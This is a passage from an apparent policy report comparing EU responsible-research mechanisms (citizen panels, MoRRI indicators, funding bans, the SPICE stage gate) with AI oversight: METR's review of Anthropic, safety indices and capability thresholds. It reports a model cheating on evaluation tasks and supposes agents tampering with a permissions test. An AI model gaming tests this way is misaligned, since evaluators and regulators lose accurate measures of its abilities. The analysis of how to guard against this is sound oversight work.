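The best evidence of what such access can achieve comes from METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which began before the September pledges. For about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the company's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

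METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. No ethicist in the Human Brain Project or in a STIR laboratory is known to have contradicted the host organisation so directly, on such an important question, using the organisation's own data.

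However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the evaluators' work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

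His concern about competitors is legitimate, but it applies most strongly to the information people need to judge this risk. Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot on misbehaving AI agents at four companies. McCandlish promised an analysis by Anthropic and new safety measures, but he did not announce any delay.

### Influence or accompaniment

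The cases differ on four points:

| Case | Access | Who pays | Power to delay work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project ethics group | Members of the consortium | The project's EU funding | None; advice only | Academic papers and public opinions |
| STIR visitors | Regular talks with individual researchers | Mostly outside research grants | None; the researcher decides | Academic papers |
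| EU sister projects | Alongside the technical teams | Separate EU grants | None | Academic papers and reports |
| Company ethics and safety teams | Potentially the widest | The company | Whatever managers allow | Usually needs company approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Donors; companies supply model access | None announced | No veto; limited redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | None announced | Own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

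To influence a research project, ethicists need at least some access to decisions that are still open. This access is the main difference between STIR, which changed some laboratory practices, and the sister projects, which accompanied the research but had little effect on it. Access may even be enough for small improvements, because researchers often have no reason to refuse them. For example, a programmer loses nothing by putting a spending limit on an account.

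When following advice would cost money, take time or damage its reputation, the host has a reason to ignore it, and this is when the freedom to publish matters most. None of the outsiders in the table could stop anything, but METR made Anthropic answer publicly for its risk report, and the neuroscientists of 2014 got a new management by taking their complaint outside the project. The ethics group also published freely, but its opinion on dual use recommended oversight in general terms and accused no one. Freedom to publish therefore helps only if the people who have it find out something specific and are willing to report it.

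Ethicists are more willing to report bad findings when their pay does not come from the project. Project funding does not prevent constructive advice, since the Human Brain Project's ethicists obtained their working group while the project was paying them. Reporting bad findings is harder for an evaluator who hopes for another contract. Evaluators can also depend on companies for things other than pay, as METR does, because it takes no fee but still needs the companies to give it access.

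Even if embedded evaluators publish a damaging report, the company still makes the development decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on those decisions. Unless a law gives an auditor or regulator power over them, evaluators depend on managers, investors or customers to act on what they publish.

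A public funder can do better at little cost by paying the ethicist in the AI agents project directly, giving her the right to attend design meetings, and having her report straight to the official who releases the next instalment of the grant. She would not need a veto, because the team would know that the official reading her reports could withhold the money.

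## Can required public engagement alter what gets researched?

Members of the public can alter what gets researched if a funder consults them before writing its calls for proposals and is willing to change those calls in response. The EU tried this twice for Horizon 2020. Some call texts visibly reflected citizens' ideas, but it is hard to tell how different the calls would have been without them. AI companies have also asked the public for advice, mostly about how a product should behave rather than what to build.

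### Agenda, design and use

The public can have a say over a research agenda, a project's design or the use of its results. For the invented project on AI research agents, a say over the agenda would mean helping to decide whether public money should go to automating AI research at all. Discussions of design might cover which actions an agent may take without a person's approval, and discussions of use might cover who may download the finished agents. Advice on design or use can prevent harm, but only a say over the agenda can directly affect the direction of research.

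Horizon 2020 mostly left public engagement to projects whose topics were already fixed, and the engagement often amounted to outreach. The Human Brain Project's citizens' workshops on dual use were meant to do more than outreach, but by then the EU had already chosen the project and was funding it.

Applicants don't control the research agenda, so a rule that every applicant must engage the public will produce more events without giving anyone a say over that agenda. If a government wants the public to influence the agenda, it has to require the funder to engage the public.

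### VOICES: citizens on urban waste

The Commission took on that duty for one subject in 2013, when a project called VOICES asked 992 people in 27 EU countries what research on urban waste should achieve. According to CORDIS, the EU's information service on research results, they met in 100 focus groups at science centres and museums. Each group had about ten members and lasted three hours. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* says participants discussed how they got rid of rubbish at home, what stopped them from doing it better, and how Europe could become a "zero waste society". They also ranked their group's ideas, using three stickers that each stood for a million euros.

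Ecsite, the science centre network that led the project, stressed that the Commission had promised to formally include the results in the main policy document for this research, a promise that few consultations start with.

Researchers in Amsterdam analysed the transcripts, and in June 2013 a small group of experts met in Brussels for two days to turn the ideas into research topics. They came from universities, environmental groups, the minerals industry and a public waste agency. Watermeyer and Rowe (2014), the project's evaluators, observed the meeting and describe it in *The Second VOICES Evaluation Report*. The ideas covered more than 30 large sheets of paper on a wall, and the experts had about an hour to read them and choose 20 each. The evaluators could not work out what criteria the experts were using. One expert later said that many of the ideas were "nonsense" and belonged in the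 bin. The group ran out of time, finished its texts at home and produced a list of 19 research issues.

The Commission's waste call for 2014–15, worth about €116 million, had seven topics, five of which referred to themes from VOICES. Watermeyer and Rowe see this as a clear link between the citizens' input and the call. But officials were already drafting the topics while VOICES was running, and when they compared the 19 issues with their drafts, much of the material matched. They also credited VOICES with identifying new areas for research, and said they could have used more of the material if it had arrived earlier.

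The themes were also so broad, with names such as "policy" and "waste treatment / management", that almost any research on waste would fit one of them. For example, officials linked a topic on recovering raw materials from products and buildings to the waste treatment theme, although the focus groups had started from household rubbish.

A better test is whether the call included citizens' new ideas. According to CORDIS, citizens mostly agreed with existing EU priorities such as less packaging and easier recycling, but they also wanted things that research had neglected: "smart bins" that help people sort waste at home, rewards for sorting it, and better information about where it goes. Watermeyer and Rowe's summary of the call mentions incentives and education but not smart bins. VOICES probably strengthened the social side of the call, but finding out by how much would require comparing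 the final text with the officials' earlier drafts.

VOICES received €1.5 million, according to CORDIS, or about 1.3 per cent of the €116 million call it advised on. Some of those involved worried about the cost, especially of translation. The price seems reasonable, provided that officials can still act on the advice.

### CIMULACT: from visions to research topics

The next attempt, CIMULACT (2015 to 2018), invited 1,088 citizens in 30 countries to describe the future they wanted, without limiting them to one field of research. They produced 179 "visions", which project staff and outside experts grouped into 12 social needs. At a workshop, about 100 citizens, experts and staff turned these needs into 48 outlines for research programmes. Another 977 people, including citizens, experts and officials, discussed the outlines at national workshops, and 3,458 people commented online.

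A final conference in December 2016 produced 23 research topics. *Report on the impact of the project* (Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues, 2018) lists the conference participants as project partners, experts, advisers and 16 Commission officials. It lists no citizens, so the people whose visions had started the process were apparently absent when others settled the wording of the topics.

Hebáková and colleagues worked for one of the project's partners, but they were careful about what they claimed. They found that 15 of the 23 topics overlapped with 22 topics in the Horizon 2020 work programme for 2018–20, and they point out that an overlap does not show that officials used the citizens' version. They also asked three independent experts to compare four pairs of topics that they had selected as good matches:

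| Subject | Overlap | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liveable cities | 91% | Only minor additions on either side |
| People and technology | 81% | The EU topic was broader |
| Sustainable transport | 58% | Citizens cared more about local links between town and country |
| Personalised medicine | 48% | Citizens wanted medicine that treats the whole person; the EU topic stressed science and technology |

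In medicine and transport, the citizens had something distinctive to say, and the EU's topics covered only part of it.

The Commission sent a questionnaire to 215 of its policy officers to find out who had used the results. Of the 23 who completed it, three had drawn on CIMULACT for the work programme. One of the three had merged three CIMULACT topics into a single call topic, which is the clearest case of influence in either project. Officers who had used the results were probably more likely to reply, so the share among all 215 may be lower. Four of the five officers interviewed separately said they had used the results in some way, sometimes to justify topics they had already chosen.

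Timing was again a problem because the 23 topics were ready only ten months before the Commission published the work programme, when officials had already drafted many of its topics. Interviewees said such a project should deliver its results more than a year before publication.

The Commission also promised less for CIMULACT than it had for VOICES. In the call that led to CIMULACT (available on CORDIS), it stated that the outcome "shall provide inputs" to later work programmes, a promise an official could meet by reading the report. VOICES had a firmer promise, a narrower subject and the involvement of the officials who were writing the call, and its results are easier to find in the final text. It is impossible to tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, but a funder can arrange all three.

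### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-documented company experiment. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for how the model should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults were asked to help write one. Participants could propose principles and vote on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, but did not meet or discuss the statements. The organisers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

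After removing duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals, the organisers had 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with each statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. The organisers chose statements by this score rather than by overall popularity. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723.

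*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because either of the two groups could block a principle by strongly opposing it. However, a small minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also identifies in earlier work on such constitutions. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3 (released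 in March 2024).

In 2023, OpenAI's "Democratic inputs to AI" programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. The programme did not consult the public itself, and OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind the company. OpenAI then formed a small team to continue the work. In August 2025, it made some changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, after surveying more than 1,000 people in several countries.

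Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a "community forum" about generative AI in October 2023. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, answered a survey, discussed in small online groups what information a chatbot should draw on and how human it should seem, and then answered the survey again. This gave people more opportunity to change their minds than Anthropic's vote did, but Meta remained free to ignore their advice.

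All three companies asked about rules of behaviour, which matter to the people who use their products, and two changed their rules. None of the companies used its exercise to ask whether it should build a more capable model, let AI systems do its research, or spend more on safety and less on new features.

### Panels that advise governments

Governments have asked the public broader questions about AI, but usually about policy rather than research budgets. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, convened a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss how the EU should handle AI. Before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, more than 11,000 people took part in an online consultation on AI for the French organisers.

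Ministers could learn about people's hopes and fears from these exercises, but neither was attached to a particular funding call, so officials had no draft to revise in response. A panel's recommendations can be excellent and still not change the research agenda, because nobody with a budget has to respond to them.

### Can citizens judge research?

The experts who dismissed ideas from VOICES had a point, because people without scientific training can rarely say which line of materials research is promising. Watermeyer and Rowe accept this and suggest that citizens identify problems and state preferences, and that scientists then work out what research might help. The policy officers interviewed about CIMULACT took the same view.

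Citizens also notice things that experts miss. Rosa, Gudowsky and Warnke, in *But do they deliver?*, compared CIMULACT's results with 16 expert studies of future research needs. Ten of the 16 covered at least one of the citizens' topics, according to Hebáková and colleagues, but the citizens added social aspects that the experts had left out. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes the experts as emphasising technology and the citizens as concerned with people and communities.

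The same division of labour would work for AI. A panel of citizens can say whether faster drug discovery is worth some risk of losing control of AI research agents, and who should bear that risk. These are questions of values, on which computer scientists have no special authority. The panel cannot judge whether the agents' software restrictions are secure.

Citizens also overlook some subjects, and organisers can make this worse. None of CIMULACT's 23 topics matched the EU's security programme, which covered terrorism, disasters and cybersecurity. The method encouraged participants to think of positive visions, and some officials liked that it turned fears into expectations. This is a serious weakness for research that could be dangerous, because a funder also needs to know what people want to prevent.

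### Who chooses the question?

Organisers can decide much of the outcome by choosing the question. The Commission had picked waste "as a resource" before VOICES began, so participants could discuss better recycling but could not ask for the money to go to housing. In Anthropic's experiment, the organisers removed proposals such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do this. This made sense for a list of principles, but it also excluded requests for a different kind of product.

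Participants have more influence when they are asked a narrow question attached to a real decision than when they are asked an open one, as long as the organisers are honest about the question's limits and let participants record that they would have asked something else. CIMULACT let people talk about anything, but others then condensed their visions so many times that it became difficult to trace an idea from a workshop to a research call.

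### Consultation as a way to win acceptance

The Commission's wish for public acceptance of new technology carried over into its consultations. According to CORDIS's summary of VOICES, scientific and technological solutions "need a societal uptake", and many of the citizens' views "legitimised" existing priorities. Officials used CIMULACT in a similar way. Critics who say RRI neglected power would expect this, since the funder still makes the decision and gains a more respectable reason for it.

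Agreement between citizens and officials is not suspicious in itself. If people in 27 countries want less packaging and the EU already funds research on it, the EU should carry on. But a consultation should be judged by whether disagreement would have had any effect. If a funder has never dropped or rewritten a topic after a consultation, people have little reason to believe that their disagreement would change anything.

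### Is deliberation too slow for AI?

CIMULACT took about 18 months to produce its final topics. A company may release several models in that time, so a panel deliberating over one could report after it has been replaced. Timing is much less of a problem for public funders. The EU plans its calls two or three years at a time and knows the timetable in advance, so both projects could have delivered in time if they had started earlier.

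An online vote is quicker, but participants cannot question an expert or hear why someone disagrees. A funder or company could instead keep a standing panel whose members already know the basics, and replace some each year. It could also ask about decisions that outlast any one model, such as whether AI systems may change their own training without human approval. Some delay would remain, but it may be worth accepting for a decision that is hard to reverse.

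### What to promise beforehand

Engagement can count only if the body that holds the money or makes the decision ties its hands a little before it knows the answer. A public funder should publish at least these commitments:

- which decision is still open, and which options it has already ruled out;
- a date for the panel's report that falls before officials draft the call;
- a chance for panel members to check what experts and officials have made of their ideas;
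- the draft call as it stood before and after the panel's report, with a written reason for every recommendation the funder rejects;
- a share of the budget that will follow the panel's priorities, even if officials would have spent it differently.

Publishing both drafts would be easy, and it would have settled most of the uncertainty about VOICES. Reserving money is harder, because officials remain accountable for how they spend it, but they could start with a small share and still let scientists judge the quality of the proposals.

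For the call on "AI that speeds up scientific discovery", a ministry could ask a panel whether the agents should work on improving AI itself, and under what conditions. If the panel said no, the ministry would either exclude such work from the call or explain publicly why it was going ahead. The team's own citizens' panel never had the option of saying no to such work.

A frontier AI developer can name one decision in advance for a panel to consider, such as whether to let agents run experiments on new models without a person's approval, even though it publishes no calls for proposals and won't show the panel its whole research plan. It would have to give the panel enough information to understand the risks, wait for its answer before going ahead, and let it publish its advice. Waiting would be a greater burden on the company than a survey about how chatbots should behave, and none of the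 three companies offered to wait in these exercises.

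## What did monitoring by indicators change, and what did it miss?

Monitoring by indicators gave the EU a rough comparison of how its member states approached RRI and tied the policy more closely to the six keys. There is little sign that it changed what researchers studied or how they handled risk. Most indicators recorded whether an organisation had a rule or ran an activity, and they described whole countries, so a project team could learn almost nothing about itself from them.

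Frontier AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will take specific precautions. Unlike the EU's indicators, a threshold ties a measurement to an action, but the action then depends on a measurement that may be very uncertain.

### Advice the Commission did not take

In early 2014 the Commission asked six experts, under the philosopher of science Roger Strand, to propose indicators for the effects of RRI. The request was routine, because the EU likes to monitor and evaluate its policies with indicators (LSE, *New report for the European Commission identifies indicators for responsible research*, 2015).

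Strand, Spaapen and colleagues (2015), in *Indicators for promoting and monitoring Responsible Research and Innovation*, listed about 100 possible indicators but advised against a standard set. They wanted the researchers, companies, funders and civil society groups in each field to choose a few together and adapt them. Medical researchers deal with patients, insurers and drug companies, while architects deal with city governments and builders, so a measure that suits one group may be useless to the other. People who had helped to choose a measure would also be more willing to learn from it. Strand, Spaapen and colleagues thought that descriptions in words might be better than numbers while the policy was still new.

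The experts also added sustainability and social justice to the six keys. One Horizon 2020 call on food security asked applicants to consider people's dietary needs, habits and preferences. The experts regarded this as a reasonable way to practise RRI, although no combination of the keys fully covered it.

The group did give the Commission a shorter list of indicators for Horizon 2020 as a whole, so officials who wanted numbers could find some in the report. It left the final choice to the research department.

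### Thirty-six indicators for countries

The Commission largely set aside the advice about working with research groups and continued with a quantitative approach. A study it had commissioned, *Monitoring the Evolution and Benefits of Responsible Research and Innovation (MoRRI)*, was already under way before Strand's group reported. For that study, Ravn, Nielsen and colleagues (2015) settled on a core set of 36 indicators. All of them described countries, even though most of the data came from organisations or individuals.

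The data had gaps. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reports that 44 per cent of the research funders contacted answered the survey, but only 18 per cent of universities and 14 per cent of public research institutes did. Organisations with more activity to report may have been more likely to reply. Some of the older material described conditions four to seven years earlier, according to Technopolis Group's *The evolution of Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* (2018). The team dropped two indicators because the data were inconsistent, which left 34.

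*Responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Mejlgaard, Bloch and Madsen, 2019) calls the result a "low-resolution map" that can help countries learn from one another. It was good enough to show, for example, that a group of eight countries including Bulgaria, Poland and Latvia had relatively equal numbers of men and women in science but did little to promote gender equality. Peter and colleagues suggest that institutions there did not act because they saw no problem. Since a country can do well on results with little effort, ranking these countries by effort alone would put them in the wrong order.

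MoRRI also found that researchers were more active in RRI when their institution gave them support, such as dedicated staff or money for public engagement, a finding that universities could use. Peter and colleagues concluded that future monitoring should pay more attention to organisations and combine numbers with qualitative research. This brought them closer to what Strand's group had recommended three years earlier, but by then the Commission had already published the last work programme of Horizon 2020.

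### Why a national figure says nothing about a project

Horizon 2020 calls cited the MoRRI indicators as a reference for the effects that projects should have, and often suggested that applicants use them, although the indicators were not made for this purpose.

One of the indicators is the share of a country's scientific authors who are women. If a country has 50,000 authors and 20,000 are women, the figure is 40 per cent. A battery project there might have ten authors, all men. A reviewer could not use the national figure to judge the project, because it would be 40 per cent whether or not the project's authors were typical of the country. Replacing all ten men with women from outside the existing pool of authors would raise the figure only to 40.02 per cent.

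The team could count the women among its own authors instead, though a percentage of ten people is not very informative. Other indicators have no equivalent for a project. MoRRI's index of national ethics committees, for example, describes institutions that a group of battery researchers cannot create or reform. Strand and colleagues had already warned that indicators of governance and public engagement would probably mean less at the lowest levels.

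### What the indicators counted

Evaluators commonly distinguish four types of indicator. The table gives two examples of each, one from MoRRI and one for the invented project on AI research agents.

| Type | What it measures | Example from MoRRI | Example for the AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, staff and facilities | National infrastructure for involving citizens in research | Staff time set aside for safety tests |
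| Process | Rules and activities | Share of research organisations with a gender equality plan | Whether someone reviews the agents' permissions before each experiment |
| Output | What the work directly produces | Share of publications that are open access | A published report of the safety tests |
| Outcome | What changes as a result | Gender pay gap among academics | How often an agent does something nobody authorised |

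Roughly 20 of MoRRI's 34 remaining indicators measured inputs or processes. Most of the others concerned the position of women in research, public attitudes and open access. None of the 34 recorded whether a funder had changed a topic, a team had altered a design or anyone had avoided a harm. According to a summary of the 2015 report on the website of Ibercivis, a Spanish citizen science organisation, the indicators covered RRI practices, and the study would address benefits to society later.

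There were good reasons to start with inputs and processes. Strand and colleagues note that a research idea can take up to 15 years to find any use, and that many people contribute along the way, so it is hard to say whose effort caused the result. By contrast, a funder can quickly check whether a university has an ethics committee.

The MoRRI team also proposed 11 potential indicators of RRI's benefits, in Technopolis Group's *Development of metrics and indicators for RRI projects D6* (2016). But the final report still urged later researchers to link observable benefits to particular activities and to stop relying on people's perceptions of those benefits. The study did not show that countries with more RRI activity had safer or more useful research.

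### When the measure replaces the goal

Indicators can also do damage. A funder that cannot easily observe whether a team takes risks seriously might use the number of safety tests as a proxy. As long as nobody is rewarded for the number, careful teams will tend to run more tests. Once grants depend on it, a careless team can run a thousand easy tests, and the number no longer distinguishes it from a careful team. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

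Strand and colleagues describe such effects in their report. An organisation may set up a team to produce data for the indicators while everyone else carries on as before. People who used to do something out of conviction may start doing it for the score, and stop when the reward stops. In universities, rewards for publishing led academics to neglect teaching. This led to indicators for teaching, which required more administrators. *Types of indicators*, guidance from the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, similarly warns that people tend to concentrate on whatever a programme measures.

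Gender equality plans show how an indicator can lose its value even if nobody cheats. MoRRI counted the share of research organisations that had such a plan. Löther, Karatas and Weber (2026) explain in *The Challenge of Studying the Institutionalization of Gender Equality* that since 2022 research organisations have needed one to get money from Horizon Europe. MoRRI may not have influenced this rule, and the rule may well do some good, because a university that has to write a plan has to look at its own figures. But when every successful applicant has a plan, a funder can no longer tell which universities treat women fairly by counting plans, and would have to look at pay, promotion or who leaves.

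Some measurement is still useful, because a funder with no data has to rely on what applicants say about themselves. Strand's group thought that some data were better than none, but that each further set of figures added less and cost more. Measurement is riskiest when an indicator is much easier to improve than the thing it stands for, as process indicators usually are.

### How the numbers fixed RRI to the keys

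The keys had begun as an administrative convenience, and the indicators made them harder to change. MoRRI's contract covered the six keys, so the team looked for data on those. It found plenty on gender equality and public engagement, which got ten indicators each, and less on ethics and governance, which got three each. Anticipation and responsiveness got none of their own, although Jack Stilgoe, who had helped to define them, was on the team. Calls for proposals then referred applicants to the indicators, so applicants who wanted to know what RRI meant found a list of measures.

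Peter and colleagues defend the keys, arguing that they draw on decades of work on science and society and that organisations and countries need some way of comparing themselves to learn from one another. Both points are fair, but comparison needs stable categories, and RRI was still changing. Once a study has collected several years of data on six subjects, adding a seventh or redefining one of them breaks the series. Strand and colleagues suggested two additions in 2015, but neither became part of the MoRRI set.

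The next EU project, SUPER MoRRI (2019 to 2023), took a different view. Woolley (2023) states in *A Monitoring Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation* that no indicator of RRI is valid regardless of context. The project studied funders, universities and individual researchers as well as countries, and used a network of national correspondents who could collect information in local languages. Its website explains where the data for each figure come from and what comparisons they can support. It also offers case studies, including some on AI.

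This was much closer to the 2015 advice, but it came late and took a lot of staff time. Horizon 2020 had stopped issuing calls by the end of 2020, and Woolley doubts whether anyone will pay for such detailed monitoring now that RRI matters less in EU policy. The 26 national measures that SUPER MoRRI took from existing sources are more likely to survive because they need less work. Several of them cover research spending, patents and joint publications with industry, which are easy to update but are weak evidence of responsibility.

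### Scores for AI companies

Researchers and campaigners have built similar indicators for AI companies. These apply to named companies instead of countries, so a company's managers can be held responsible for its score in a way they could not be for a national average.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, checks whether AI developers disclose 100 kinds of information, from the origin of a model's training data to how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had introduced new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. Changing the indicators makes it harder for companies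 to prepare for the assessment, but it also makes trends harder to follow.

The index mainly measures an output, the information a company publishes. Here the proxy is close to the goal of transparency, since a company that discloses more to improve its score has become more transparent, though not necessarily safer. A developer could earn points for candidly describing a serious weakness in its model and still not fix it. The researchers also found that the leading AI companies in their sample ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

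The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety itself. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind followed with a C. But none of the eight scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people. Anyone who read only the overall grades would miss this, much as a national average hides an all-male research team.

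The experts can consider evidence that a checklist would miss, such as whether a company's safety plan is believable. But their grades are harder to reproduce, and the institute's own views may influence which questions they answer. Neither index requires a company to act on a bad score. Any effect comes through the customers, investors, staff or legislators who read it, and MoRRI's rankings of countries had the same limitation.

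### Thresholds that trigger precautions

A capability threshold is based on what an AI model can do, rather than on a company's processes or outcomes in the world, and it specifies in advance what should happen when a model reaches it. It therefore includes a version of the responsiveness that the EU's keys left out. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity illustrates the three steps of this version.

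The company has to describe the ability it is worried about before measuring it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity at roughly the point where a model with suitable tools, but no human help, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. Testers then give the model hacking tasks and try to get its best performance, since a weak attempt would make it look safer than it is.

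Second, the company compares the results with its description. This takes judgement, because "many" systems has no set number and a test range differs from a real power station. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level.

Third, the company acts as it has promised. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development. According to Reuters, when OpenAI announced its suspicion in August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, two days after the designation, but restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported. The "Critical"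 designation therefore limited who could use those abilities but did not prevent the model's release.

AI developers' promises to apply safeguards when a model crosses a threshold are far more definite than anything in Horizon 2020. If MoRRI had found that a country's public engagement had collapsed, nobody would have had to do anything. The weak point of the promises is that the same company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges the result and chooses the safeguards. Developers might not keep their promises when doing so costs them money, but even a company that intends to keep them has to know when its model has crossed the threshold.

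### One model, three readings

METR's tests of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how hard that can be. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The model and the tasks were the same, but the estimates differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated by using some trick to get a good score instead of doing the task.

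Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 out of 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 out of 70 | 57% |
| As success | 70 out of 100 | 70% |

On the first count, the model succeeds less than half the time, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. On the other two, it is longer. If cheating is common on long tasks, the choice of count can change the estimate a lot, and METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest.

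If a regulator had ordered extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below the threshold on one reading and well above it on the other two. The higher readings are also doubtful because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It did not regard any of the June figures as robust.

Neither counting all cheating as failure nor counting it all as success is obviously right. A manager deciding whether to use the model for real work should count cheating as failure, because the work is not done. For a safety team, though, counting it that way perversely makes a model look less capable the more often it tricks its testers. Counting every trick as a success would overstate the model's ability, because a model that can find a flaw in a scoring program may still be unable to complete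 a project that takes a person several weeks.

Developers can deal with part of this by deciding how to count cheating before they run the test, when they do not yet know which answer would suit them. They can also decide where the burden of proof lies. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. If a developer always does this, it takes precautions unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold, so a wide range of readings leads to more caution. But this policy also causes false alarms, which delay useful products and keep tools from honest security researchers.

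A public funder could write a similar rule into the grant for the AI research agents. If the agents must pass a permissions test before they get internet access, the grant should state how many runs the test needs and how many violations it allows. It should also count tampering with the test as a violation. Otherwise, the team could discard the runs in which agents tampered as invalid and report a clean result.

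## When have public funders stopped or redirected research?

Public funders have stopped research when they could name the activity they objected to and had the authority to withhold money for it. The EU did this in Horizon 2020, through the same law that introduced RRI. A British research council delayed an outdoor test of climate engineering until the team abandoned it, and the US government has twice halted work on dangerous pathogens. Other funders have tried to redirect research by reserving money for a goal. Some of these measures affected harmless projects, and others left the work free to continue with money from elsewhere.

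### Bans inside Horizon 2020

Article 19 of the regulation that set up Horizon 2020 (European Union, 2013) barred funding for research aimed at human reproductive cloning, research intended to make heritable changes to the human genome, and the creation of human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells. It also limited the whole programme to civil applications.

RRI appears in Article 14 of the regulation, twelfth in a list of 15 matters that should receive "particular attention". An official who paid for a cloning project would plainly have broken the law, but nobody could say how much attention to RRI was enough. The regulation also requires the Commission to monitor cross-cutting topics every year, and its examples include gender equality, small companies and climate spending, but not RRI.

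A footnote allows research on cancer treatment of the ovaries and testicles, which might otherwise count as changing the genome of future children. The EU could fund research on existing embryonic stem cells, depending on the proposal and on national law. The European Commission's *Article 34 — Ethics and Research Integrity* put the bans into each grant agreement and added that the EU would not pay for the destruction of embryos.

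A precise rule also gives its opponents something specific to challenge. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative "One of us"* describes a petition to end EU funding for anything that destroys human embryos or presupposes their destruction. More than 1.7 million people signed it, and the Commission declined the request in 2014. The petitioners could still name the article they wanted to change, and the Commission had to answer publicly.

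The bans probably stopped very few projects, since reproductive cloning was already illegal in much of Europe. They also did not prevent excluded work from going ahead with other money. British law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence, so a team in Britain could use national or charitable funds. The EU itself now funds military research through the separate European Defence Fund, which it opened in 2021 with a budget of nearly €8 billion.

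### A stage gate for a balloon

The British case is SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million project to find out whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Three research councils paid for it, chiefly EPSRC. The team planned to hold up a hose with a balloon and spray about 150 litres of water, roughly two bathfuls, from a height of one kilometre. The results would help to model a full-scale system working at 20 kilometres.

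The physical risk was negligible, and the project had already passed ethical review, according to Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*. But it would also have been Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. EPSRC therefore added a stage gate, a point at which a project may continue only if a panel finds that it meets set criteria. Macnaghten chaired the panel, which consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists. In June 2011 it reached these verdicts:

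| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending more work |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as evidence comes in | Passed, pending more work |
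| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Passed, pending more work |

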